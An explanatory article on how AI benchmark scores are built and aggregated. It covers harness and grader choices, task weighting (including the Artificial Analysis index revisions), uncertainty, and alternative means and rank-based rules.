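# Aggregation and uncertainty in AI benchmark scores

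## How model outputs become one score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers, governments and buyers use benchmarks to compare AI models, especially large language models (systems that produce text in reply to text), and usually quote the result as one percentage. MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice benchmark, has roughly 16,000 questions across 57 subjects, and a model's score is normally the percentage it answers correctly.

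A benchmark score depends on many steps between the questions and the final percentage. LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, has reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on nominally the same benchmark, MMLU. In *Every Eval Ever*, a project that collects evaluation results from many sources in one format, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap to the software that sent the questions to the model and collected its answers.

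### One item, from prompt to mark

An *item* is one question or task in a benchmark. Suppose one item is a science question with four options, and the answer key lists C as correct.

The *harness* is the software that sends items to the model, supplies any tools and collects the answers. It first puts the question into a prompt. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared the prompts that four popular code libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. Two of the libraries tell the model to finish with a line that gives "Answer:" and a letter. Another lists the options and adds "Let's think step by step". The libraries' default temperatures, which control how much chance enters the model's choice of each next word, are 0.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. These differences exist even though GPQA-Diamond is about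 as simple as a benchmark gets.

The model then writes its reply, which the harness cuts off at a length limit or at a stop sequence (a string of characters that ends the reply wherever it appears). Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* and found that one ended every reply at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 begins with its reasoning, so the harness cut off its replies before they reached an answer. When the auditors let the model finish and stripped out the reasoning, its score rose by 85.9 percentage points.

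A *missing output* is an item that the model attempted but that yielded nothing to grade, because of a refusal, crash, timeout or unreadable reply. Evaluators handle these items differently, but a common default is to mark an empty reply wrong and keep it in the count. *Scoring Policy* sets out this default for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software.

If there is a reply, it goes to the *grader*, which is the program, person or model that marks the answer. For the science question, a short program can look for a letter in the expected place and compare it with C. Coding items usually come with tests, which the grader runs on the model's code. Open-ended answers are harder to grade, so evaluators often give them to a second model along with written marking guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to check this second model's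 grading against human judgements on a representative sample. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and their AI institutes.

Some items require the model to carry out a task rather than answer a question. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

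The grader gives each reply a mark, usually 1 or 0 but sometimes a fraction for partial credit. The mark depends on the marking rule as well as the reply. On one of the cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues marked the same replies from the model Primus-Merged under two rules supplied with the benchmark. The model scored 0.3% when the whole reply had to match the key and 80.0% when only the beginning did. When Anthropic tested its own model Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which measures whether agents can reproduce published research, the first score was 42%. The grader had rejected 96.12 where the key had 96.124991…, some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved chance, so nobody could reproduce them exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold (the prompts, tools and control software that let a model work as an agent), the score was 95%.

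Berriche and colleagues write the whole process as a chain of functions. For a benchmark $b$ and a model $m$, the score is

$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b)))).$$

The formula reads from the inside out. $D$ is the set of items, and $P$ turns them into prompts. $I$ is inference, in which the model produces replies under particular settings. $E$ extracts an answer from each reply and marks it, and $A$ combines the marks. The model being tested enters only at $I$, and people choose everything else. An evaluator who has kept the replies can change $E$ or $A$ and recompute the score exactly, but changing $P$ or $I$ means running the model again.

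An agent's benchmark score depends on more than the model. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) treats the test subject as a configuration of base model, scaffold, tools, prompts, stopping rule, grader and budget. To draw conclusions about the model alone, an evaluator would need to test several scaffolds per model and several models per scaffold.

### From many marks to an aggregate

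A *run* is one complete attempt by a model at every item of a benchmark, and it produces one mark per item. Evaluators who make several runs have to reduce the marks for each item to one. By default, Inspect takes the mean of the attempts (*Scoring Metrics*), while lm-evaluation-harness, another widely used harness, takes the first attempt (*scoring and metrics*). Either way, the result estimates *pass@1*, the expected share of items that the model solves in a single attempt. Some evaluators instead report *pass@k*, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which can be much higher. An item that a model solves half the time counts 0.5 towards pass@1 and about 0.94 towards pass@4.

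A *slice* is a subset of items that the evaluator reports separately, such as one task type, language or risk. A slice's score is the mean of its items' marks. An *aggregate score* is a single number computed from the results on many items or slices.

A fictional benchmark has 1,000 items in three slices. The third slice consists of requests for help with cyber misuse, and the correct response is to refuse. Two fictional models, A and B, have each completed one run.

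| Slice | Items | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 600 | 480 (80.0%) | 420 (70.0%) |
| Science | 300 | 180 (60.0%) | 198 (66.0%) |
| Cyber-misuse requests refused | 100 | 60 (60.0%) | 90 (90.0%) |
| All items, counted equally | 1,000 | 720 (72.0%) | 708 (70.8%) |

B's 180 coding failures include 40 empty outputs, which the grader marked wrong. The other 140 are faulty answers.

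Model A is ahead by 1.2 points. Is it the better model?

The bottom row is one case of a general form. If slice $k$ has mean mark $\bar{x}_k$ and weight $w_k$, and the weights add up to 1, then

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \bar{x}_k.$$

In an *item-weighted average* (or micro-average), every item counts equally, so each slice's weight is its share of the items. For A, this gives 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 60 = 72.0. In a *slice-weighted average* (or macro-average), every slice counts equally, so each weight here would be one third and the totals would differ.

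The formula involves several choices, most obviously the weights, which evaluators often don't choose deliberately. lm-evaluation-harness' *Groups & Benchmarks* documents the item-weighted average as the default, and Inspect's grouped total also runs over all items unless the user specifies otherwise. An evaluator who keeps these defaults gives coding 60% of the score if 600 of the benchmark's 1,000 items happen to be coding items.

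The weights also determine how much each kind of success counts relative to the others. A leads by 12 items because it got 60 more coding items right, but 18 fewer science items and 30 fewer refusals. One working program counts exactly as much as one refusal of a dangerous request. Some people may want that weighting, but probably few would choose it if they saw it written down.

The slice-weighted average also depends on how the items are divided into slices. Splitting coding into Python and JavaScript slices would raise coding's share of that average from a third to a half, but would leave the item-weighted average unchanged. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a common scale to the average scores of many benchmarks, acknowledges the same weakness in its own method, where splitting one benchmark into two similar halves effectively doubles its weight.

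Someone also has to decide which outputs count in the denominator of each slice mean, including whether B's forty empty outputs do. The marks must also run in the same direction. Batzner and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.31, which is good on a measure of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor as a pass@1 on coding. Even within the fictional benchmark, a refusal earns 1 on a misuse request and 0 on a coding item. Finally, the total can't be calculated without a value for every slice. If nobody had tested B on the misuse requests, B would have a *missing score*, which is a different problem from an empty output, and would have no total until someone dropped the slice or estimated a value for it.

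### How far the number might move

If the evaluator repeated the whole evaluation, Model A's score would probably not be exactly 72.0% again. The *standard error* estimates how much the score would typically vary. Formally, it is the estimated standard deviation of the score over repetitions of the sampling that it accounts for. Evaluators usually calculate it by dividing the standard deviation of the marks by the square root of the number of items, which gives about 1.4 points for Model A.

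A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. For A, the usual 95% interval runs from about 69.2% to 74.8%. The 95% describes the method rather than any single range. If evaluators repeated the sampling many times and built a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value.

The word "repetitions" is ambiguous because an evaluation can be repeated in more than one way. *Question variance* is the somewhat different score the model would have got on other items of the same sort. *Run variance* is the change in score when the same model repeats the same items under the same setup. *Setup variance* is the change that comes from the evaluator's choice of prompt, grader, harness or interface. The usual method treats the 1,000 items as a draw from a larger pool and ignores setup variance. It can therefore give an interval of plus or minus three points around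 a score that another harness would move by fifteen, which is roughly what happened to LLaMA.

The most useful quantity for comparing A with B is the *paired difference*, the difference between the two models' scores on each item. It averages 1.2 points here. Its uncertainty depends on how often the models disagree, which can't be calculated from the table. On coding alone, the two models could have solved as few as 300 of the same items or as many as 420. Counting the disagreements requires the scores for individual items, which Batzner and colleagues' format stores in an optional file beside the aggregate.

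### Three questions people ask of a score

Someone who reads "72.0%" may want to know how the model did on these particular items. This is *benchmark accuracy*, the model's expected performance on exactly the items in the benchmark. A single run only estimates it, since another run might produce 715 or 726 right answers, but the estimate doesn't need to generalize to a wider population of items. Huang describes two leading entries on SWE-bench, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, with success rates of 0.792 and 0.788, or 396 problems against 394. Counting is enough to determine which entry solved more problems in the released results.

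More often the reader wants to know the model's *generalized accuracy*, its expected performance on the wider population of similar items, including those nobody has written yet. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, points out that evaluators commonly report one accuracy figure without stating which of the two quantities they mean. The choice affects the conclusion, since two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which needs wider intervals. Generalized accuracy also requires more assumptions. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) lists the statistical ones: the items represent the population, the test set is independent of whoever takes the test, and there are enough items. Training a model on the questions violates the independence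 assumption, however many items there are.

A standard error does not directly show whether a model is fit for a given use. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists treating average accuracy as fitness for high-stakes work as a common mistake, since how a model fails in such work matters as much as how often. The government network's guide bases the choice of metric on its purpose, with mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. A firm that wants a coding assistant for its own engineers may care mostly about the difference between 80% and 70%. A firm about to open a chatbot to the public would probably start with the 40 misuse requests that Model A failed to refuse. It would have to read the replies, because a vague hint and a working exploit both score 0.

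## Weighting tasks in an average

Model A's lead of 1.2 points over Model B depends on item-weighting, which gives coding 60% of the total. If the three slices count equally, A scores (80 + 60 + 60) / 3 = 66.7% and B scores (70 + 66 + 90) / 3 = 75.3%. B now leads by 8.7 points, although no item's mark has changed.

Evaluators can also set the weights by hand. A firm might weight coding at 80%, science at 15% and refusals at 5% for a coding assistant, but give refusals half the weight for a public chatbot.

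| Weights (coding / science / refusals) | Model A | Model B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-weighted (60 / 30 / 10) | 72.0 | 70.8 | A by 1.2 |
| Slice-weighted (one third each) | 66.7 | 75.3 | B by 8.7 |
| Set for a coding assistant (80 / 15 / 5) | 76.0 | 70.4 | A by 5.6 |
| Set for a public chatbot (20 / 30 / 50) | 64.0 | 78.8 | B by 14.8 |

Item-weighting makes sense when the mix of items matches the mix of requests the model will get in use, because the score then estimates how often the model succeeds on a typical request. It makes less sense when the number of items in each slice mostly reflects how easy they were to produce. Slice-weighting removes the effect of these counts, but it gives a slice of 20 items the same weight as a slice of 2,000. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, compromises by weighting each family of similar tasks in proportion to the square root of its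 size.

To see how fragile a lead is, it helps to write it as a sum over slices. If $d_k$ is A's score minus B's score on slice $k$, then A's overall lead is

$$D = \sum_k w_k d_k.$$

With item weights, A's lead is 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 6 − 0.1 × 30 = 1.2 points. Moving a share $t$ of the weight from slice $i$ to slice $j$ changes the lead by $t(d_j - d_i)$. A is 10 points better on coding and 30 points worse on refusals, so each percentage point of weight moved from coding to refusals reduces A's lead by 0.4 points. Moving three percentage points eliminates the lead, so an evaluator who had chosen weights of 57/30/13 instead of 60/30/10 would have reported a tie. It is hard to imagine an argument that would settle which set of weights is correct.

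### Weight and influence

A slice's stated weight can be a poor guide to its effect on the ranking. If two models score the same on a slice, $d_k$ is zero and the slice contributes nothing to the gap between them, whatever its weight. If every model scores 97% on a test that makes up half of a benchmark, the ranking depends only on the other half. A slice's influence on the ranking is roughly its weight multiplied by the spread of scores across models.

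*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial research tasks, scores 13 models on nine metrics and takes the plain average, so each metric has a nominal weight of one ninth. On one metric, which penalises duplicate tool calls, all the models score between 0.906 and 1.000. On another, which measures whether the model chose the right tools, they range from 0.109 to 0.896. The gap between the best and worst scores is therefore more than eight times as large on the second metric as on the first, although both have the same weight.

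An evaluator can also change a test's influence on an average without changing its weight, by removing problems. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, includes a set of research-level physics problems called CritPt in its composite index. The company dropped the 30 of CritPt's 70 problems that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. Suppose two of those models solve 60 and 55 of the 70 problems. They are 7.1 percentage points apart on the full set and 12.5 points apart on the remaining 40, so at the same weight, the test contributes 75% more to the gap between their index scores.

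The choice of scale has a similar effect. AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of long business projects, produces Elo ratings, which come largely from head-to-head comparisons and have no natural percentage equivalent. According to its methodology page, the company converts each rating to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A model rated 1,812, the top rating in October 2026, gets 65.6%, and a model rated 1,000 gets 25%. Dividing by 4,000 instead would have halved the gap between them without changing the test's published weight of 15%.

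### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on about ten tests. The company sets the weights by hand, and it revised both the tests and the weights several times in 2026.

| Version (2026) | Agents / knowledge work | Coding | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4.0 (January) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| v4.1 (June) | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% |
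| v4.2 and v4.3 (September) | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| v5 (October) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The June revision deliberately moved weight towards agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 20% of the weight to GDPval-AA v2 (office work), 16% to Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) and 14% to τ³-Bench Banking (customer service). Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, had 12%. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had 8%, and GPQA, CritPt and a test of reasoning over long documents had 6% each. The remaining 12% went to AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, with 8% for accuracy and 4% for not making up answers.

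The order at the top of the ranking stayed the same after this change, but the order in the middle shifted. In a June 7 copy of the scores in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 60.2. Nine days later, under v4.1, they scored 56 and 55. Among models with downloadable weights, MiniMax M3 fell from 54.7 to 44, DeepSeek V4 Pro from 51.5 to 44, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro from 53.8 to 42, which moved MiMo from second to third among the three. Reweighting alone may not explain this, since the company replaced three tests with newer versions and removed a fourth at the same time.

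The September revisions separate the two causes better. Under v4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Version 4.3 kept all four category weights but replaced two tests that together carried 15% of the total weight, and the two models then tied at 53. On the new version of Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis measured 59.1% for Astra and 52.0% for Fable. At a weight of 10%, that difference gives Astra 0.7 index points over Fable. A reader who follows only the published category weights would miss the reason for the change in ranking.

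Smaller changes to the tests affect scores less. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the graders for three tests and updated a fourth, and most models' scores moved by less than a point.

Version 5 returned to four equally weighted categories, but with a substantially different set of tests. Claude Opus 5.5 leads at 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 55. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points in v4.3 to 12 in version 5, where the best open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, although its developer had not yet released the weights. Kimi scores highest of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (67%), but it trails Opus 5.5 by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, and by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, a new test of scientific research tasks. Those two tests, weighted at 10% and 15%, account for about 7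 of the 12 points. A reader who mostly wants a model for command-line work might reasonably ignore much of that gap.

Individual items also have very unequal weights, even when categories are weighted equally. The table shows each test's weight in v5.0.1 divided by its number of items, which is the number of index points a model gains by solving one more item reliably. It leaves out AA-Briefcase (15%), because Elo ratings can't be divided this way, and the part of AA-Omniscience that rewards models for not making up answers (5%).

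| Test | Weight | Items | Index points per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 | 0.250 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | 0.214 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 0.152 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 0.114 |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 0.050 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 0.010 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 0.008 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 3,000 | 0.003 |

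Solving four more CritPt problems would raise a model's index score by one point, which was the gap between the top two models in October. Gaining that point through accuracy on AA-Omniscience would take 300 more correct answers, so one CritPt problem counts 75 times as much as one of those answers.

Setting the nine tests' weights by hand may be reasonable, because a research problem in physics involves much more work than recalling a fact. Weighting all 5,156 items equally would produce a stranger index, with AA-Omniscience making up 58% of the total and CritPt less than 1%. But with the hand-set weights, luck on 40 problems can noticeably move the total, and a standard error for the index would have to reflect that.

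### When a ranking survives reweighting

Cao and colleagues tested whether their ranking of 13 models depended on using a plain average of nine metrics. They first dropped each metric in turn and ranked the models by the average of the other eight. They then split the metrics into two equally weighted groups, which raised the weight of the three metrics computed by formula from a third of the total to half, and also tried three groups. Finally, they replaced the mean with the median.

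They compared the rankings with *Kendall's tau*, a measure of agreement based on pairs. If two rankings put $C$ pairs of models in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The lowest value in any of the tests was 0.974, and the same three models always came out on top. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, so a tau of 0.974 means that exactly one pair changed places: (77 − 1) / 78 = 0.974. In the grouped and median versions, the pair was Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, which were only 0.004 apart to begin with.

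The ranking is robust mainly because the metrics are correlated and the models' scores are far apart. Claude Opus 4.6 has the best score on six of the nine metrics, and the overall scores range from 0.412 to 0.788. With scores this spread out, most of the 78 pairs of models are very unlikely to switch order under any sensible weights, so a high tau is weak evidence about the close pairs that a buyer is likely to be choosing between.

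The tests also changed the weights only moderately. GPT-5.4, third overall, scores higher than Opus 4.6 on whether the final answer is factually correct (3.00 against 2.65 on a five-point scale). If that metric had about 48% of the weight and the other eight shared the rest equally, the two models would tie. Someone who cares mostly about getting the right answer might well choose a weight like that, so the result may not hold for every purpose, even though it is robust to small changes in the weights.

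Changing how tasks are weighted can reverse the ranking of two models. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 100 tasks of the kind that junior investment bankers do, such as building a valuation spreadsheet or a pitch deck. Averaged over all the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 53.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 53.2. The published breakdown has five workflow categories, one of them a pooled "other". If the five categories are weighted equally, Gemini scores 51.0 and Opus scores 54.7.

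That lead comes from very few tasks. Two of the five categories contain only three tasks each, and equal weighting raises those six tasks from 6% of the total to 40%. If only the three large categories are weighted equally, Gemini is ahead again, by 53.8 to 53.5. A reader should probably treat the two models as level on this benchmark overall and compare them by category. Opus is nearly 9 points better on client and marketing materials, while Gemini is about 6 points better on financial modelling.

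GPT-5.4 scores higher than GPT-5.2 in all five categories, so every $d_k$ is positive and no set of category weights can put GPT-5.2 ahead. When neither model wins every category, the formula for moving weight shows that the lead changes by at most the share of weight moved times the range of $d_k$ (the largest minus the smallest). If that product is smaller than the lead for the largest share anyone could reasonably want to move, the order can't change. For Models A and B, the range is 40 points and the lead is 1.2 points, so the order is certain to hold only if less than 3% of the weight moves.

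### How to choose the weights

Many evaluators use equal weights by default. The main argument for this is that nobody can easily adjust the weights afterwards to favour a particular model. Evaluators also avoid debating how much more physics should count than spreadsheets, although equal weights still imply an answer. In the fictional benchmark, equal slice weights make one refusal item count as much as six coding items, only because there are six times as many coding items.

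The choice of what to weight equally matters too. FinTrace gives equal weight to nine metrics, so the six that a language model judges make up two thirds of the total. Two of the other three reward brevity and the absence of repeated calls. The weakest model tested, Qwen-3.5-9B, gets a perfect score on both because it makes few tool calls or the wrong ones. These two metrics supply more than half of its overall score of 0.412. An evaluator who chose the weights deliberately would probably not give a model two ninths of the total credit for wasting no steps on a task that it fails.

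Another approach is to set weights by intended use. Artificial Analysis also publishes six indexes for particular professions or fields. They are built largely from the same tests, but their weights reflect how often each capability comes up in the work. AutomationBench-AA, which covers workflows across business software, makes up 35% of the strategy and operations index but 5% of the law index. The law index is more useful to a lawyer than a general total.

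Weighting tasks by frequency is questionable, though, when some failures are much worse than others. Avoiding made-up answers gets 15% of the weight in the finance and legal indexes but 10% in the healthcare index, whose description mentions fabricated drug interactions and doses. A rare error that injures a patient should arguably count for more than its frequency implies.

One way to account for the stakes is to weight tasks by economic value. Lau and colleagues surveyed bankers to estimate how common and how valuable each kind of work is, and used the answers to set the mix of tasks. Bankers also wrote the marking criteria for each task and gave each criterion a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical). A task's score is the weighted share of criteria met. Tasks have 150 criteria on average, so a model can earn a respectable score while failing several critical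 ones. GPT-5.4 passed all the critical criteria on only 2% of tasks. Weights can't prevent this, because strengths offset failures in any average unless a separate rule overrides the score.

Lau and colleagues also checked the scores against bankers' judgements, and evaluators could do the same for other hand-set weights. Bankers compared work by GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on the same tasks without knowing which model had produced it. Excluding ties, they preferred the higher-scoring work 75.9% of the time overall and 82.6% on accuracy, but only 51.7% on formatting. This fits the intended weights, since senior bankers had advised giving technical correctness the most weight and presentation much less. The percentages are rough because there were only 30 comparisons.

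Economic value works less well as a weight for tasks outside paid work. Declining to help with a cyberattack is not paid work, so weights based on wages would give the misuse slice of the fictional benchmark no weight, and Model A would lead by a clear margin.

The remaining option is to publish no total. In Artificial Analysis's October results, six different models lead at least one of the nine tests, which a single ranking hides. But readers who have to choose one model will still combine the scores, probably in their heads and less consistently than a formula would. A compromise is to print the components beside the total. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model designs, shows the overall index with a score for each category. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, made up of 40.6 on knowledge work, 18.9 on coding, 13.0 on science and 31.7 on general questions. Someone choosing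 a model for office work would learn much more from the knowledge work score than from the total. Raschka also keeps scores from different versions of the index separate, since a difference between them may come from the tests as well as the model.

Publishing results over a range of weights lets readers see whether their own priorities would change the order. In the fictional benchmark, A leads whenever ten times the coding weight is more than six times the science weight plus thirty times the refusal weight. This is true for about 16% of all possible sets of three weights, but that isn't the probability that A is better, since nobody would choose many of those sets. The condition itself is more useful because readers can use it to work out how much weight coding needs for A to draw level. Coding needs 37.5% of the weight if refusals get none, and 75% if science gets none.

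A published range also makes it harder for a developer to pick the one set of weights that puts its own model first. The evaluator should fix the range before seeing the scores and explain why the weights at its ends are plausible. Otherwise the range could be narrow enough to hide how much a lead depends on the weights, or wide enough to make almost any ranking look arbitrary.

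## Other means, ranks and fitted capability scales

An average makes sense only if its components share a unit. The three slices of the fictional benchmark share one, because each score is a percentage of items marked correct. Many real collections of tests mix accuracies with Elo ratings and speedups (how many times faster a program runs after a model has edited it). Adding an accuracy of 0.72, a speedup of 3.1 and a rating of 1,650 gives a total that depends almost entirely on the rating.

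Evaluators can convert the scores to a common scale, use only the models' ranks on each test, or fit a statistical model that estimates one underlying capability from all the results.

### Normalization

*Normalization* converts scores to a common scale before anyone averages them. The usual formula takes a lower reference point $L$ and an upper one $U$:

$$x' = \frac{x - L}{U - L}.$$

Artificial Analysis converts Elo ratings to percentages with this formula, using $L$ = 500 and $U$ = 2,500. For multiple-choice tests, $L$ is often the score a model would get by guessing. With four options, a score of 40% becomes (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 20%. On a test with free-form answers, where guessing earns almost nothing, 40% stays at 40%.

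Some evaluators set $L$ and $U$ to the lowest and highest scores among the models tested, which makes each model's result depend on the others. Suppose two models are rated 1,500 and 1,400, and the ratings of all the models tested range from 1,000 to 1,800. After normalization, the two models are 12.5 points apart. If someone adds a model rated 600, the gap shrinks to 8.3 points, so the test has a third less influence on the comparison even though its weight hasn't changed.

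Another option is to subtract the average score across models and divide by the standard deviation. Every test then has the same spread, so a test's influence roughly matches its weight. This would correct the unequal influence of FinTrace's nine metrics. But if all the models score nearly the same on a metric, stretching those small differences to match the other metrics may mostly magnify noise.

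### Geometric and harmonic means

For speedups and other ratios, the choice of mean matters as well as the scale. For $n$ ratios $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the geometric mean $G$ and the harmonic mean $H$ are

$$G = (r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n)^{1/n}, \qquad H = \frac{n}{\sum_i 1/r_i}.$$

Suppose one agent makes a program four times as fast and leaves a second program unchanged, while another agent doubles the speed of both.

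| | Speedups | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4 and 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Agent 2 | 2 and 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Whether Agent 1 wins, ties or loses depends on which mean is used. If both programs originally took equally long, the harmonic mean of the speedups is the speedup in total running time. For example, if each took 100 seconds, Agent 1 cuts the total from 200 seconds to 125, a speedup of 1.6, and Agent 2 cuts it to 100, a speedup of 2. The arithmetic mean of the speedups has no such interpretation. It also favours Agent 1, whereas the arithmetic mean of the remaining running times favours Agent 2, at 50% of the original compared with 62.5% for Agent 1.

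The geometric mean gives the same ranking whether scores are divided by the baseline or the baseline by scores. The ranking also doesn't depend on the choice of baseline, because changing the baseline for one program multiplies every agent's mean by the same factor. For the same reason, the geometric mean can combine tests with different units, as long as a zero on each test means none of the quantity being measured. It doesn't work for Elo ratings, because adding 500 to every rating doesn't change how the models compare but can change the order of their geometric means.

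The choice of mean makes little difference when scores are similar in size. With equal slice weights, Model A and Model B have arithmetic means of 66.7 and 75.3, geometric means of 66.0 and 74.6, and harmonic means of 65.5 and 74.0. The choice matters more when a score is close to zero. A model with slice scores of 90, 90 and 0 has an arithmetic mean of 60, but its geometric and harmonic means are both zero.

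SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks in which agents edit real software to make it run faster, has this problem. For each task, the evaluators divide the agent's speedup by the speedup that an expert's edit achieved. They then take the harmonic mean of these ratios, raising any ratio below 0.001 to that floor:

$$\text{score} = \frac{498}{\sum_i 1/\max(r_i,\, 0.001)}.$$

A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the denominator. Beating the expert can reduce that amount by at most 1, but a task at the floor adds 1,000. The scoring treats a failed edit as no edit, so if the expert made a program 200 times faster, an agent that fails on that program adds as much to its denominator as it would by matching the expert on 200 tasks.

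Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, calculated how much each task contributed to the denominator of the score for eight agents, each built on a different model. The worst ten tasks, 2% of the benchmark, made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the denominator, depending on the agent. For the agent built on Claude Opus 4.5, a single task made up 33.6%. If that agent had matched the expert on that task, its score would have been about 0.34 instead of 0.225.

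Chen and colleagues then raised the floor to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2.

| Model behind the agent | Official score (rank) | Score with floor of 0.5 (rank) | Tasks faster than the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 (1) | 0.904 (3) | 212 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 (2) | 0.867 (5) | 228 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 (3) | 0.952 (1) | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 (4) | 0.944 (2) | 259 |
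| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.116 (5) | 0.767 (7) | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.106 (6) | 0.818 (6) | 185 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 (7) | 0.888 (4) | 235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 (8) | 0.613 (8) | 38 |

Six of the eight ranks change. Opus 4.5 is officially first even though four of the agents below it beat the expert on more tasks. The floor of 0.5 is arbitrary too, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and some users will want a heavy penalty for severe slowdowns. But a reader who saw 0.225 against 0.155 would probably conclude that the first agent was better at optimising code in general, although its lead comes mostly from having fewer severe slowdowns.

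GSO, a similar benchmark with 102 tasks, counts the share of tasks on which the agent at least matches the expert. The official rankings of the same eight agents on GSO and SWE-fficiency disagree on 9 of 28 pairs (Kendall's tau of 0.36). GPT-5 is seventh on one and second on the other. When Chen and colleagues scored SWE-fficiency's results by GSO's rule, the disagreements fell to 6. The scoring rule therefore explains part of the disagreement, but the benchmarks also contain different tasks.

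### Ranks and win rates

An evaluator can avoid units by using only the order of the models on each test. *Average rank* is a model's mean position across tests. *Mean win rate* is the share of other models that a model beats on a test, averaged over tests. The *Borda count*, from voting theory, gives the lowest-ranked model on each test 0 points, the next-lowest 1, and so on, then adds up each model's points across tests. When there are no ties, the three rules produce the same overall order.

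Ranks discard the margins between models. In the fictional benchmark, Model B beats Model A on two of the three slices, so it leads under a rank rule. Its lead would be the same if its advantage on refusals were one item instead of thirty.

A less obvious problem is that the order of two models can depend on a third. The following example splits the coding slice into Python and JavaScript and the science slice into physics and chemistry, and adds a fictional Model C.

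| Slice | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 82% | 72% | 75% |
| JavaScript | 78% | 68% | 70% |
| Physics | 58% | 64% | 50% |
| Chemistry | 62% | 68% | 54% |
| Cyber-misuse requests refused | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| **Mean win rate, A and B only** | 40% | 60% | |
| **Mean win rate, all three** | 70% | 60% | 20% |

Before C is added, B beats A on three of the five slices and leads. C then finishes between A and B on both coding slices, so B is now two places behind A on those. C finishes last on the other three, so B is still only one place ahead of A there. A now leads, although A's and B's answers haven't changed. C is worse than A on every slice, so A's developer could overtake B by releasing a weaker version of A. Averaging the raw scores avoids this problem, because C's results don't affect the comparison of A with B.

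*Pairwise majority* is also immune. It ranks one model above another if the first does better on more of the tests, so B stays ahead of A by three slices to two. But the rule can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and then it gives no ranking.

Rank rules offer some protection against training on the test. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, compare a leaderboard to an election in which the datasets vote for models, and training a model on a dataset's questions to bribing a voter. They ask how many datasets a developer would have to target to take first place, assuming that training on a dataset puts the model at the top of that dataset's ranking and changes nothing else.

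They treated each model on a leaderboard in turn as the one the developer wants to promote, and took the median across models. On MMLU, with 22 models and 57 subjects, the result was 16 subjects if the leaderboard used the arithmetic mean and 44.5 with the mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks and results for 4,507 models, it was 13 tasks with the mean, 12 with the median or pairwise majority, and 22 with the mean win rate.

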